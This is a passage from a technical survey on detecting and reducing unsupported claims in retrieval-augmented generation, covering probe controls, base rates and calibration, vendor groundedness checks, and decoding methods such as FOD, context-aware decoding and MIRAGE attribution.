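For the hardest set, Gemini 2.5 Flash received each question with its context and correct answer, and wrote specified types of hard negatives (deliberately plausible wrong answers). On this set, probes given only the answer did nearly as well as probes given the full input.

Magata and Shimomura also used *PHANTOM*, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents. A probe with access to all the text reached an average precision of 0.97. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of that improvement over the baseline, which is the score of a random ordering. For example, if half the answers were wrong, the baseline would be 0.50 and the answer-only probe would score about 0.88. The context did contribute something, since a small gap remained between the two probes. On TruthfulQA, a set of short human-written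 answers with no retrieved context, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly.

Two further controls tested for a flaw in the experiment itself. One shuffled the labels. The other, the hash-answer control, presumably replaced the answer's wording with a meaningless code. The results indicate that the signal came from the answers' natural wording.

A probe could identify bad answers from their wording, because a model asked to insert a plausible falsehood writes differently from one asked to answer correctly, perhaps with more specific details. If many of the bad training answers end with an invented sum of money, the probe could learn to flag "The repairs cost two million euros". It would then keep flagging that sentence even after the operator published a notice confirming that figure.

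A similar concern applies to *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025), which trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Gemma 2 models as they processed text written by other models. GPT-4.1 models wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated continuations of news articles, using different prompts for each, and the probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail. It reached 0.75 on ContraTales, a set of stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning. For example, a story about a bald character might end with the character setting off for a haircut, a sentence that looks ordinary on its own. The lower score would be expected if the news result came partly from wording, although logical contradictions may simply be harder to detect.

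In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. They say the prompt already contains the correct answer in four of the datasets. On one of these, HaluEval, a word-similarity score with no access to the model had an AUROC of 0.98. However, this score had an advantage because it compared the hallucinated answer with the correct one, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. Stronger evidence is the drop in their own hidden-state probe's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

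Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on RAGTruth are less convincing. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. SAPLMA, the older hidden-state classifier, scored 0.46, whereas *CORTEX* reported 0.860 for it on RAGTruth's question answering. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 responses, 400 for training, and their probe has 49,164 inputs. Too little training data could explain near-chance results, so these results don't show that hidden states lack information about faithfulness.

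A probe can also predict the label from the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) studied probes that predict, before a model answers from memory, whether its answer will be right. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B gets most questions right in some domains and most wrong in others, so a probe can succeed by recognising the domain. They estimated the accuracy a probe could reach from the question alone and subtracted it from the probe's total accuracy. The differences between tasks in RAGTruth allow the same kind of shortcut.

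A high answer-only score doesn't prove that the full monitor ignores the passages, because unsupported claims may be less plausible on average. Keeping the answer fixed and changing the passage is a more decisive test.

| Control | What changes | What a monitor that checks support should do |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Training labels, at random | Score near 0.5 |
| Answer only | No question or passages | Lose most of its accuracy |
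| Question and answer | No passages | Lose most of its accuracy |
| Changed passage | One fact in the passage; same answer | Change its verdict |

In the tower example, "Its lifts closed on 3 May" would appear once with the original notice and once with a notice dated 9 May. Every answer then appears in both classes, so a detector that ignores the passages has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Vankov and colleagues used a similar design, removing two crucial sentences from an abstract and keeping the answer. Replacing a fact instead of deleting it also keeps the prompt about the same length.

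### Change the task, the generator and the language

Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without further training. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The question answering result is less reassuring than it looks because Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the wording in HaluEval is very informative about the labels. The poor result on summaries is more worrying because RAGTruth includes summaries, so the probes had already been trained on that task.

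Singh and colleagues found that some signals reversed direction on new data rather than just weakening. On LLM-AggreFact, this happened to between six and nine of their 19 signals, depending on the observer, so values that had indicated an error now indicated a sound answer. Balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, below MiniCheck's 75%. They blame document length, because they had cut their training sources to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000.

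Testing the monitor on a new generator requires removing all of that generator's responses from the training data. The training and test sets also need different source documents, because the other five generators answered the same prompts. When Rathmayr and colleagues did both, AUROC changed by an average of −0.003, and they put the possible loss at about 0.02. However, a current model probably makes fewer and subtler errors than these six generators.

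Both of these studies used English text, and so did Hussain and Kantarcioglu. A monitor for another language needs labelled examples in that language, particularly if it includes an entailment checker.

### From AUROC to a decision

Suppose a monitor that has passed these tests flags 80% of unsupported sentences and 20% of supported ones at some threshold. If 100 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, it correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 supported sentences. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported, is 80/260, or 31%.

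The share of unsupported sentences, the base rate, changes this result without any change in the monitor or its AUROC:

| Unsupported sentences | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 35% | 280 | 130 | 68% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

False alarms also accumulate over an answer. If they occurred independently, a sound answer of ten sentences would have an 89% chance of at least one. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% would reduce that chance to 40%, which is still too high for a system that stops at every alarm.

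Rathmayr and colleagues' results show the effect of the base rate. With a threshold of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the full test set, where about 35% of responses contain errors. On the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where about 10% contain errors, its F1 was about 0.40. The same change in base rate would lower the F1 of the monitor in the table from 0.74 to 0.44, so the base rate explains most of the probe's drop.

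Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a sentence is unsupported, $C_m$ the cost of missing an unsupported sentence and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Letting the sentence through has an expected cost of $pC_m$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as harmful, as it might be in a medical answer.

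Many monitors produce scores that aren't probabilities, but the same reasoning works with counts from labelled data. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same monitor catches 50% of unsupported sentences and flags 5% of supported ones. At a 10% base rate, it misses 30 more errors per 1,000 sentences than the first setting but raises 135 fewer false alarms. The first setting is therefore better only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a 35% base rate, this break-even ratio falls to about 0.9.

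### Calibration, and when to repeat it

The cost formula requires a calibrated score, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the sentences scored 0.7 are unsupported. Expected calibration error measures how far a monitor's scores are from calibrated. It groups the scores into bins, compares the average score in each bin with the fraction of sentences that are unsupported, and averages the differences, weighted by bin size. The error was 0.073 to 0.088 for Rathmayr and colleagues' probes on the pooled test set, but as high as 0.121 on a single task.

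Isotonic regression is a common way to correct the scores. It uses labelled data to convert each score into an observed error rate, never assigning a lower rate to a higher score. Singh and colleagues fitted it separately for different kinds of data because the score distributions on RAGTruth and HaluEval differed so much that mixing them made the results worse.

If only the base rate has changed, a formula can correct the probability. With $\pi$ as the old base rate and $\pi'$ as the new one,

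$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A calibrated score of 0.5 at a 35% base rate of unsupported sentences becomes 0.17 at a 10% base rate. The threshold on the old score would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.83 to keep flagging only sentences that are more likely unsupported than not.

A new generator usually changes more than the base rate. Its errors may be harder to spot, and the monitor's scores may shift if they are computed from the generator's probabilities or hidden states. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted a probe with the model loaded at one numerical precision and ran it with the model at another, AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. A change of model, precision, retriever or prompt is therefore a reason to label new sentences and set the threshold again.

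The number of labelled errors limits how accurately one can estimate the monitor's catch rate, the share of unsupported sentences it flags. If 10% of sentences are unsupported, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 of them, and an estimated catch rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error is four points.

### When the generator's internals are closed

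For a closed model, a separate observer model can supply the internal signals, as in SynCheck's stand-in test. O'Neill and colleagues published a probe on a model that didn't generate the text in 2025, although Rathmayr and colleagues later wrote that they knew of none before their own.

The Grounding Probe, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. The observer reads the passages, question and finished response in one forward pass, without generating anything.
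2. The method averages the hidden states of the response tokens at one middle layer.
3. It rescales this average and reduces it to 512 numbers.
4. A logistic regression, trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses, turns those numbers into a probability that the response contains something unsupported.

Reducing the number of inputs keeps a probe from memorising its training data. Without this step or stronger regularisation, one probe fitted that data almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on the test set.

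| Observer | AUROC | Time per response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 119 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 198 ms |

LettuceDetect scored 0.864 on the same responses, and averaging its score with the 14B probe's gave 0.924. Asking the observers directly whether a response was unsupported gave only 0.418 to 0.728. The hidden states therefore contained more information than the models' verdicts, but those verdicts came from a single untuned prompt. A 14B judge in Bouke's study reached 0.853 on RAGTruth sentences, so better prompting would probably close some of the gap.

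The probe scores complete responses and doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Using it during generation would require retraining it on sentences or unfinished answers. Rathmayr and colleagues have isolated length but no other feature that might accompany unsupported text, so an answer-only run would be a valuable next test.

A May 2026 study by Singh and colleagues compared seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It combined 18 groups of signals, mostly attention to the source, feed-forward activity and logit-lens readings, but also a score from a separate text-based hallucination detector. Results varied little with size. The smallest observer, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 0.825 and the largest, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.837. The paper's results for each generator mean little because the processed data had no generator labels and the groups are artificial.

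Of the three studies, only *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested answers from a 2025 model. It computed ReDeEP's context and parametric scores for each sentence with Qwen3-0.6B, trained a classifier on them, and flagged an answer if the classifier labelled any of its sentences unsupported. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers about company financial reports, the classifier had 62.9% precision, 94.0% recall and an F1 of 75.4%. GPT-5, prompted as a judge, had higher precision (91.7%) but lower recall (66.3%), for an F1 of 76.9%. These percentages fit a test set with 83 unsupported answers, of which the classifier caught 78 while raising 46 false alarms.

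All of the labels were machine-generated. LettuceDetect labeled the answers, and Tan and colleagues kept those where at least one of two LLM judges agreed with it. A classifier trained on these labels can learn LettuceDetect's labeling patterns, which gives it an advantage over a prompted GPT-5. Computing the scores took 42 seconds per example, far too slow for a live monitor. Tan and colleagues did not find in Qwen3-0.6B the link between ReDeEP's context score and copying heads that Sun and colleagues had reported for Llama models.

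### What the providers' checks inspect

Large providers sell or publish groundedness checks that compare texts, so they work even when the model's internals are closed. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service that takes a source, a question and a response, and returns one score for grounding and another for relevance. The customer chooses the minimum scores. The stricter of its two tiers, Classic, lowers the grounding score even for reasonable inferences, while Standard allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. The same response can receive different scores in the two tiers, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds on their own data before switching. With streamed output, the relevance check may mark a response as irrelevant only after the user has seen all of it.

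Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* also compares a text with supplied sources. Its fast mode returns only a yes-or-no result, while a slower mode explains which segments lack support. A preview feature rewrites the text to match the source, for example by changing an interest rate of 5% to 4.5%. The service supports only English, whereas AWS's Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish.

The service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* can check any text, including human-written text, in less than half a second. Its support score rises with the fraction of claims that the supplied facts support, according to Google Cloud, so one invented sentence in a long answer may barely lower the score.

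OpenAI's *hallucination detection* checks a response by searching a store of reference documents. This test differs slightly from the others because a claim can pass if a document supports it, even if the generator never received that document. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a similar output check for RAG answers.

None of these descriptions mentions the generator's attention, hidden states or token probabilities, so the checks can assess whether the source supports the answer but not whether the generator used it. The changed-passage test is easy to run on them because the customer can edit the source, resubmit the same answer and see whether the score falls.

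## Acting on a warning while the answer is being written

In the worked example, the monitor gave "The repairs cost two million euros" a score of 0.09. The system then has to decide what to do with that sentence and with the rest of the answer.

The simplest response is to abstain, or refuse to answer at all. This discards the opening year and the closing date, which the passages support, along with the cost. Wu and colleagues tested abstention by withholding any answer in which SynCheck scored a sentence below 0.7, so a single false alarm was enough to withhold a sound answer. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the average number of propositions per answer fell from 9.8 to 3.7, with refusals counted as zero. Among the answers that remained, the share of supported propositions hardly rose, from 0.607 to 0.613.

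### Retrieving again

The cost of the repairs may be in a document that the first search missed. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which searches again when the next sentence contains an unlikely token:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the draft becomes part of the answer.
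3. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query, retrieves documents and has the model write the sentence again with those documents in the prompt.

If $\theta$ is 0.4 and the model gives "two" a probability of 0.30, the sentence about the cost triggers a search. Using the draft as the query is risky because a wrong detail can distort the search. In the paper's example, the draft has Joe Biden attending the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware. FLARE therefore either removes the unlikely words from the query or has GPT-3.5 write a question about them, such as "How much did the repairs cost?" On four tasks, with a GPT-3.5 model as the generator, FLARE matched or beat methods that retrieve once or at fixed intervals.

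FLARE is designed to make answers correct and is less suited to ensuring that documents support them. A draft that passes the probability test comes entirely from the model's memory, and no document has to support it. The lowest token probability, which the test uses, is also a poor guide to support. Each new search replaces the earlier documents, so the operator's notice could be gone from the prompt when the model writes about the lifts again. If no document gives the cost, the second attempt may be another guess.

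### Choosing among several answers

A system can also generate several candidates and keep the best one. Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to write special markers that grade text on qualities such as whether the source document supports it. It uses these grades to rank candidates written from different documents. When Wu and colleagues used the support marker to score other models' sentences, its average AUROC was 0.627 for Llama 2 7B and 0.661 for Mistral 7B. A ranking based on such a weak signal can't be very reliable, though Self-RAG may grade its own writing better than it grades other models' sentences.

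They also tried reranking with SynCheck, sampling six complete answers and returning the one with the highest average sentence score. For Llama 2, this raised the share of supported propositions from 0.628 to 0.745 on question answering but lowered it from 0.766 to 0.621 on biographies of famous people. Averaged over all six test sets, reranking did no better than greedy decoding, which writes one answer by always taking the most probable token. Random sampling probably adds more memorized material about famous people. Reranking also can't remove one bad sentence from an otherwise good answer.

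### FOD: going back and searching

Faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD), Wu and colleagues' own method, keeps the text before the warning and looks for a better continuation. It works as follows:

1. The model writes greedily, and SynCheck scores each sentence as it ends.
2. At the first sentence that scores below 0.7, FOD deletes that sentence and keeps everything before it.
3. The model samples three new versions of the next sentence, and FOD drops any that score below 0.85.
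4. FOD keeps the two partial answers, or beams, with the highest average sentence score. The model samples three continuations of each, and FOD prunes them in the same way.
5. The search stops when a beam reaches the end of the answer or when no candidate survives. FOD returns the beam with the highest average.

In the answer about the tower, the first two sentences scored 0.93 and 0.96, so FOD keeps them and deletes the third. Suppose the model then samples these replacements, with invented scores:

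| New third sentence | Score | Average with the first two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is repairing them. | 0.95 | 0.947 | Kept |
| Visitors therefore can't use them at present. | 0.88 | 0.923 | Kept |
| The work will take several months. | 0.31 | | Dropped |

If the model ends both beams there, FOD returns the one about the operator, although only the other beam directly answers the visitor's question about whether the lifts are running. That beam scores lower because it contains an inference from the notice. The search favors supported text and doesn't measure whether the answer is useful. If all three candidates had scored below 0.85, FOD would have returned only the first two sentences.

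### What FOD gained and lost

An automatic checker judged whether the passages supported each proposition in the final answers. The table gives the share of propositions it found supported, which Wu and colleagues call faithfulness, and the number of propositions per answer. Both are averaged over the six test sets. "Backtracking only" ends the answer just before the first sentence that scores below 0.7.

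| Method | Llama 2 7B: supported | Propositions | Mistral 7B: supported | Propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.607 | 9.8 | 0.619 | 9.7 |
| Abstention | 0.613 | 3.7 | 0.633 | 4.8 |
| Reranking | 0.604 | 11.0 | 0.599 | 10.6 |
| FOD, backtracking only | 0.680 | 5.3 | 0.688 | 5.2 |
| FOD, full | 0.697 | 6.3 | 0.668 | 8.1 |

For Llama 2, the full method had the highest share of supported propositions, but its answers were about a third shorter than greedy ones. Multiplying the two figures within each test set gives rough counts per answer. Unsupported propositions fell from about 3.9 to 2.0, and supported ones from 5.9 to 4.2. Shorter answers don't explain the whole gain, because FOD still beat greedy decoding when Wu and colleagues cut both methods' answers to the same number of sentences.

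For Mistral, adding the search gave a worse average than backtracking alone. The largest drop was on data-to-text writing, where the search lengthened answers from 4.7 to 13.6 propositions. The supported share fell from 0.603 to 0.440, barely above the 0.431 from greedy decoding. By the same rough count, only about a third of the added propositions were supported, although every new sentence had to score at least 0.85. On the FActScore biographies, full FOD scored 0.439, below the 0.482 from greedy decoding. Picking the highest-scoring candidates may be part of the problem, since it favours sentences that the monitor overrates.

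The checker's accuracy on data-to-text is also doubtful. It marked only 44% of the propositions in Llama 2's greedy answers as supported, while RAGTruth's human annotators had found no error in 81% of the sentences in that model's earlier answers. The share for propositions should normally be higher than the share for sentences, because one unsupported proposition makes a whole sentence count as unsupported. The averages also leave out empty answers. With backtracking alone, Mistral's question-answering responses averaged only 1.3 propositions, so many of them were probably empty.

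### What a threshold guarantees

FOD guarantees that every sentence it returns scored at least 0.7, or at least 0.85 if it came from the search. Wu and colleagues describe this as a bound on the minimum faithfulness of a sentence, but it is only a bound on the monitor's score. In one of their examples, Llama 2 describes a Mexican restaurant in California and mentions complaints about incorrect orders and rude staff. The record printed with the example contains one review, a favourable one, yet the sentence scored 0.801 and would pass the first stage. (The paper may have shortened the record.)

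Even a calibrated threshold gives a weak guarantee for a whole answer. If each of ten sentences independently had an 85% chance of being supported, all ten would be supported only about 20% of the time. Choosing the best of several candidates can also spoil the calibration. The threshold also doesn't ensure that the answer includes everything the user needs, such as a condition attached to a rule.

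### Changing the next-token probabilities

FOD waits for a finished sentence before it acts. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead changes the probabilities at every token. It uses the context contrast to raise tokens that the passages made more likely. In the notation used earlier, where $P_i$ is the distribution with the passages and $Q_i$ the one without them, the new distribution is

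$$P'_i(v) \propto P_i(v)\left(\frac{P_i(v)}{Q_i(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of CAD's adjustment. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the probabilities from the earlier example, the "3" in "3 May" rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The invented "two" rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, because the passages hardly affect it. CAD can help the model pick the right date from the notice, but once the model has written "The repairs cost", CAD can't stop an amount from following.

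The evidence on CAD is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that, for Llama 2, CAD raised the supported share on question answering from 0.628 to 0.710 but lowered it on the FActScore biographies from 0.489 to 0.278. On the biographies of famous people, answers grew from 9.5 to 22.4 propositions and the supported share fell from 0.766 to 0.611. *Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with Llama 3 8B, CAD raised the factual precision of FActScore biographies from 71.2% to 74.5%. Shihab and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on separate data and used a newer model and a different measure, so the two results don't directly conflict.

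Later methods vary the strength from token to token. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes AdaCAD, which sets the strength from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and COIECD, which treats tokens differently depending on whether the passages conflict with the model's memory. The paper's own method adds a bonus to the scores of tokens that the source supports, and one version weights this bonus by attention and similarity in meaning.

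Grounded Decoding changes what the second run reads. CAD's second run sees the question without the passages, while this one sees the passages without the question. If $R_i$ is the resulting distribution, the method takes a weighted geometric mean:

$$P'_i(v) \propto P_i(v)^{1-\eta_i}\,R_i(v)^{\eta_i}, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\rho_i}{1+\rho_i}$$

This is the distribution that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, P) + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, R)$, so a larger $\rho$ pulls it closer to what the passages alone make likely. The weight rises when the two runs disagree and falls when the retriever gives the documents low relevance scores. In a biography of a novelist, $\eta$ was 0.66 at the birth year "1947" and 0.08 at "was".

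Shihab and colleagues report that the method raised FActScore precision from 71.2% to 84.5% and citation F1 from 47.5% to 58.6%. The number of facts per answer fell only slightly, from 24.5 to 23.4. When they replaced the passages-only run with a question-only run, precision fell to 76.5%, so most of the gain came from giving the second run the passages rather than the question. However, if the passages describe several people or events, the passages-only run may drift from the one the question is about. Like CAD, the method also can't resolve "The repairs cost", since both runs have to continue the same words.

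### Changing the network's internals

Sun and colleagues base their method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), on their account of errors. AARF compares ReDeEP's suspicion score for each token with a threshold. If the score is higher, AARF multiplies the output of the selected copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the selected late feed-forward layers by a number below 1. These factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly. AARF does not redirect the heads' attention, which had already reached the relevant text in 77.5% of the errors analysed.

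The evidence that this helps is weak. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more truthful, but its prompt labelled them "AARF" and "Baseline", which could have influenced its judgment. The prompt also discouraged ties. The comparison covered only truthfulness, so it doesn't show whether such large changes make answers less fluent or complete. The settings also don't carry over between models, since the RAGTruth threshold was 0.4 for the two Llama 2 models and 0.0 for Llama 3 8B.

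### Blocking single tokens

*LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) puts a detector between the model's scores and the choice of token. At each step, the detector checks the most likely candidates against the passages and heavily penalises any it classifies as unsupported. To save time, the system skips the check when the top candidate's probability is above a set value.

The simplest detector is a rule that rejects any number absent from the passages. It would block "5 May" if no 5 appeared in the notice. On RAGTruth's summary prompts, it cut unsupported numbers in digits from 68 to 23 for Qwen2.5 14B, from 157 to 22 for Mistral 7B and from 71 to 25 for Llama 2 7B. Some models spelled out numbers instead, and the rule would miss these, as in "two million euros". When spelled-out numbers were counted too, the reduction was between 52% and 65%. The rule would also accept "The repairs cost 1889 euros",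 because 1889 appears in Passage 1. It would reject a correctly calculated percentage if it wasn't in the passages.

For other kinds of claim, Beccard trained a neural detector with 68 million parameters. It reads only from left to right, so a token's score doesn't change as the rest of the answer is written. With an ordinary detector trained on complete answers, the score can change. But people labeled the tokens after reading complete answers, and some tokens become unsupported only because of what follows. The detector's F1 was 0.39, and it caught at most 44% of the unsupported tokens.

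Its effect differed sharply between models. Unsupported spans fell by 26.6% for Llama 2, but the changes for Qwen (down 3.7%) and Mistral (up 1.7%) were not statistically significant. Beccard attributes this to tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into tokens. The detector was trained with the Llama 3.1 tokeniser and may misjudge text that another model splits differently. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama 2's tokeniser also differs from Llama 3.1's and has a much smaller vocabulary. Llama 2 was also the only model for which the detector ran at every step, which may explain its larger improvement. Running the detector equally often on all three models would separate the two explanations. The remaining errors were counted with LettuceDetect, which was also trained on RAGTruth, so it may miss the same errors as the new detector.

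### Forcing exact quotations

In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) go further and rule tokens out entirely, but only inside quotations. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The system then allows only tokens that continue an exact run of text from a passage or close the bracket, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. In "Its lifts closed on [3 May]", once the model has written "3" inside the bracket, it can only close the bracket or continue with whatever follows a "3" in one of the passages.

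Across three models and four datasets, between 98.1% and 100% of the bracketed spans were exact quotations. When Signé and colleagues only asked the models to quote, the figure ranged from 37.1% to 96.4%. They attribute the remaining failures mostly to tokenisation. If the model writes the bracket and the next letter as one token, the system doesn't detect the bracket and the constraint never starts.

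Unlike a threshold on a monitor's score, this constraint gives a real guarantee, but only that the bracketed text is quoted from a source. The model can write anything outside the brackets, so "The lifts will reopen on [3 May]" would pass even if the source gives that date for something else. The model can also quote the wrong passage. With Qwen3 4B, the quoted text matched the reference answer in 32.6% of cases with the constraint and 32.8% without it. The method suits fields such as aircraft maintenance, where the exact wording of a procedure matters, but the surrounding sentence still needs a support check.

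### What each response costs

These timings come from different models and hardware, so each is meaningful only against its own baseline.

| Method | Effect on time |
|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | From 12.5 to 24.1 ms per token |
| Grounded Decoding | From 12.5 to 25.0 ms per token |
| LettucePrevent, number rule | 5% to 9% longer per answer |
| LettucePrevent, neural detector on Llama 2 | About 8.4 times as long per answer |
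| Exact quotation, on medical passages | From 1.6–2.5 to 6.0–6.6 seconds per answer |
| FOD | About 30 seconds per answer on two GPUs |

FOD's running time depends on how many candidates the hardware can generate at once. Wu and colleagues say that it would take no longer than CAD with one GPU per candidate, or six in their set-up. It would still use far more computation and delay what the user sees. An interface normally shows each word as the model writes it, but FOD has to score each sentence before showing it. Once the search begins, FOD has to hold back the rest of the answer, because the search may choose a different beam.

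Fluency changed little. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, CAD scored 0.85, Grounded Decoding 0.89 and ordinary RAG 0.88. With Llama 3.1 8B, forcing exact quotations lowered word overlap with the reference answers only from 0.447 to 0.445. Incomplete answers are a more serious problem, at least with methods that delete text. If omitting a warning from the answer would be as harmful as inventing one, replacing the flagged sentence or marking it for a person to review is safer than silently removing it.

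The number rule is a sensible first choice for answers that quote figures without calculating them. Ending the answer at the first warning needs no extra candidates and gave most of FOD's gain in support for Llama 2 and all of it for Mistral, but the system must then tell the user that the answer is incomplete. The full search is worth the extra computation only if tests on the system's own data show that the sentences it adds are supported.

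### When the passages are wrong

If the encyclopedia passage misprinted the opening year as 1899, most of the methods above would push the model towards repeating the mistake or prevent it from correcting the year. FLARE is the exception because it can accept sentences from the model's memory. A support monitor would mark the wrong year as supported, since Passage 1 states it.

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, propose Intent-Guided Decoding, which lets the user's instruction decide how far to trust the passages. In strict mode, the user asks for an answer based only on the context. In truth mode, the user asks for the correct answer and warns that the context may mislead. The method combines the ordinary distribution $p_{\text{user}}$ with one from a run told to follow the context and one from memory alone:

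$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{p_{\text{mem}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ favours the context, as in CAD, while a negative one favours memory. It stays at zero when the context and memory runs largely agree. When they disagree, its sign depends on the mode and on which run has the lower entropy, and its size depends on how reliable the favoured source appears. The method estimates memory's reliability by asking the question in three ways and comparing the answers. If memory consistently ranks its own answer well above the context's, and the ordinary run doesn't rank the context's answer higher, the method returns the remembered answer directly.

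Jin and colleagues tested truth mode on three sets of questions with misleading contexts and three with sound ones. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5 14B, in per cent:

| Test set | Context | Ordinary RAG | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictBank | Misleading | 12.0 | 55.4 |
| NQ-Swap | Misleading | 42.0 | 77.0 |
| CounterFact | Misleading | 36.0 | 89.4 |
| KILT-NQ | Sound | 74.2 | 70.8 |
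| TriviaQA | Sound | 90.2 | 85.6 |
| SQuAD | Sound | 94.2 | 87.8 |

Both runs in each row had the same instruction to be sceptical, so the instruction alone wasn't enough. Across all five models, accuracy rose by 13 to 65 points with misleading contexts and fell by 0.6 to 7.2 points with sound ones. In strict mode, the method made Qwen2.5 14B follow altered contexts more closely, from 63% to 81% on NQ-Swap.

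Truth mode helps overall only if the passages are wrong often enough. For Qwen2.5 14B, it gained an average of 43.9 points on questions with misleading contexts and lost an average of 4.8 on the others, so it breaks even when about one question in ten has a misleading context. The real break-even point is probably higher, because the misleading sets over-represent facts that models know. This model answered 61% to 93% of those questions correctly without any context. It could restore 1889 from memory but not correct a wrong closing date in the operator's notice.

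Truth mode also conflicts with a support monitor. If the passage wrongly gives 1899 and the model writes the correct year, 1889, the claim is true but unsupported, and the monitor should flag it. Suppressing that alarm would also let through false claims the model makes from memory. A system that allows such corrections could instead show the user both years and mark which one came from the passage.

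## Tracing an answer to passages with gradients and attention

A system has to trace each claim to its source to mark which year came from a passage, and a support check can't do that. MIRAGE (Qi et al., 2024) uses the generator's probabilities and gradients to find the passages that influenced each part of an answer.

### Origins in machine translation

MIRAGE adapts PECoRe, a method for translation systems that read the preceding sentences as well as the current one. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe. French has two words for "they", so whether a system should write "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" or "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" depends on whom an earlier sentence mentioned. PECoRe first finds the translated words that depend on the earlier sentences, then looks for the earlier words that influenced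 them.

Sarti and colleagues tested each step on 650 English-French translations in which people had marked the dependent words and the clues. KL divergence identified the dependent words as well as or better than measures based only on the probability of the written token. Gradients were the most robust method for finding the clues. The best single attention head lost the most accuracy when the system had to find the dependent words by itself. These tests measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotators, not whether the marked clues changed the translation.

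PECoRe also exposed cases where a model used the context badly. One system translated a 26-00 sports win as "26:00", apparently because the preceding text gave a time as "10:00".

### MIRAGE step by step

In RAG, the retrieved passages take the place of the earlier sentences. Given a finished answer, MIRAGE works as follows:

1. It runs the model over the answer with and without the passages and computes the KL divergence at each token.
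2. It selects the tokens whose divergence reaches a threshold.
3. For each selected token $y_i$, it finds the token $y_i'$ that the model would have written at that point without the passages, keeping the answer so far.
4. With the passages back in the prompt, it computes how sensitive the difference between the two tokens' probabilities is to each passage token $c_j$.
5. It keeps the passage tokens with the highest scores, either the top three or the top 5%.
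6. It cites the passages that contain those tokens and merges the citations within each sentence.

The score in step 4 is the length of a gradient:

$$a_{ij} = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(P_i(y_i) - P_i(y_i')\big) \big\rVert$$

Without the operator's notice, the model might have written "Its lifts closed on Monday". The gradient then shows which passage words the choice between "3" and "Monday" is most sensitive to. Words that support both continuations equally get low scores. If the date in the notice gets the highest score, MIRAGE cites Passage 2.

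The printed formula fails when the model would have written the same token without the passages, but with less confidence. The divergence can still be high enough to select the token, but $y_i'$ equals $y_i$, so the difference and all its gradients are zero. PECoRe avoids this by subtracting a probability from the run without context. Anyone reimplementing MIRAGE from the paper has to handle this case separately.

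### Which tokens depend on the passages

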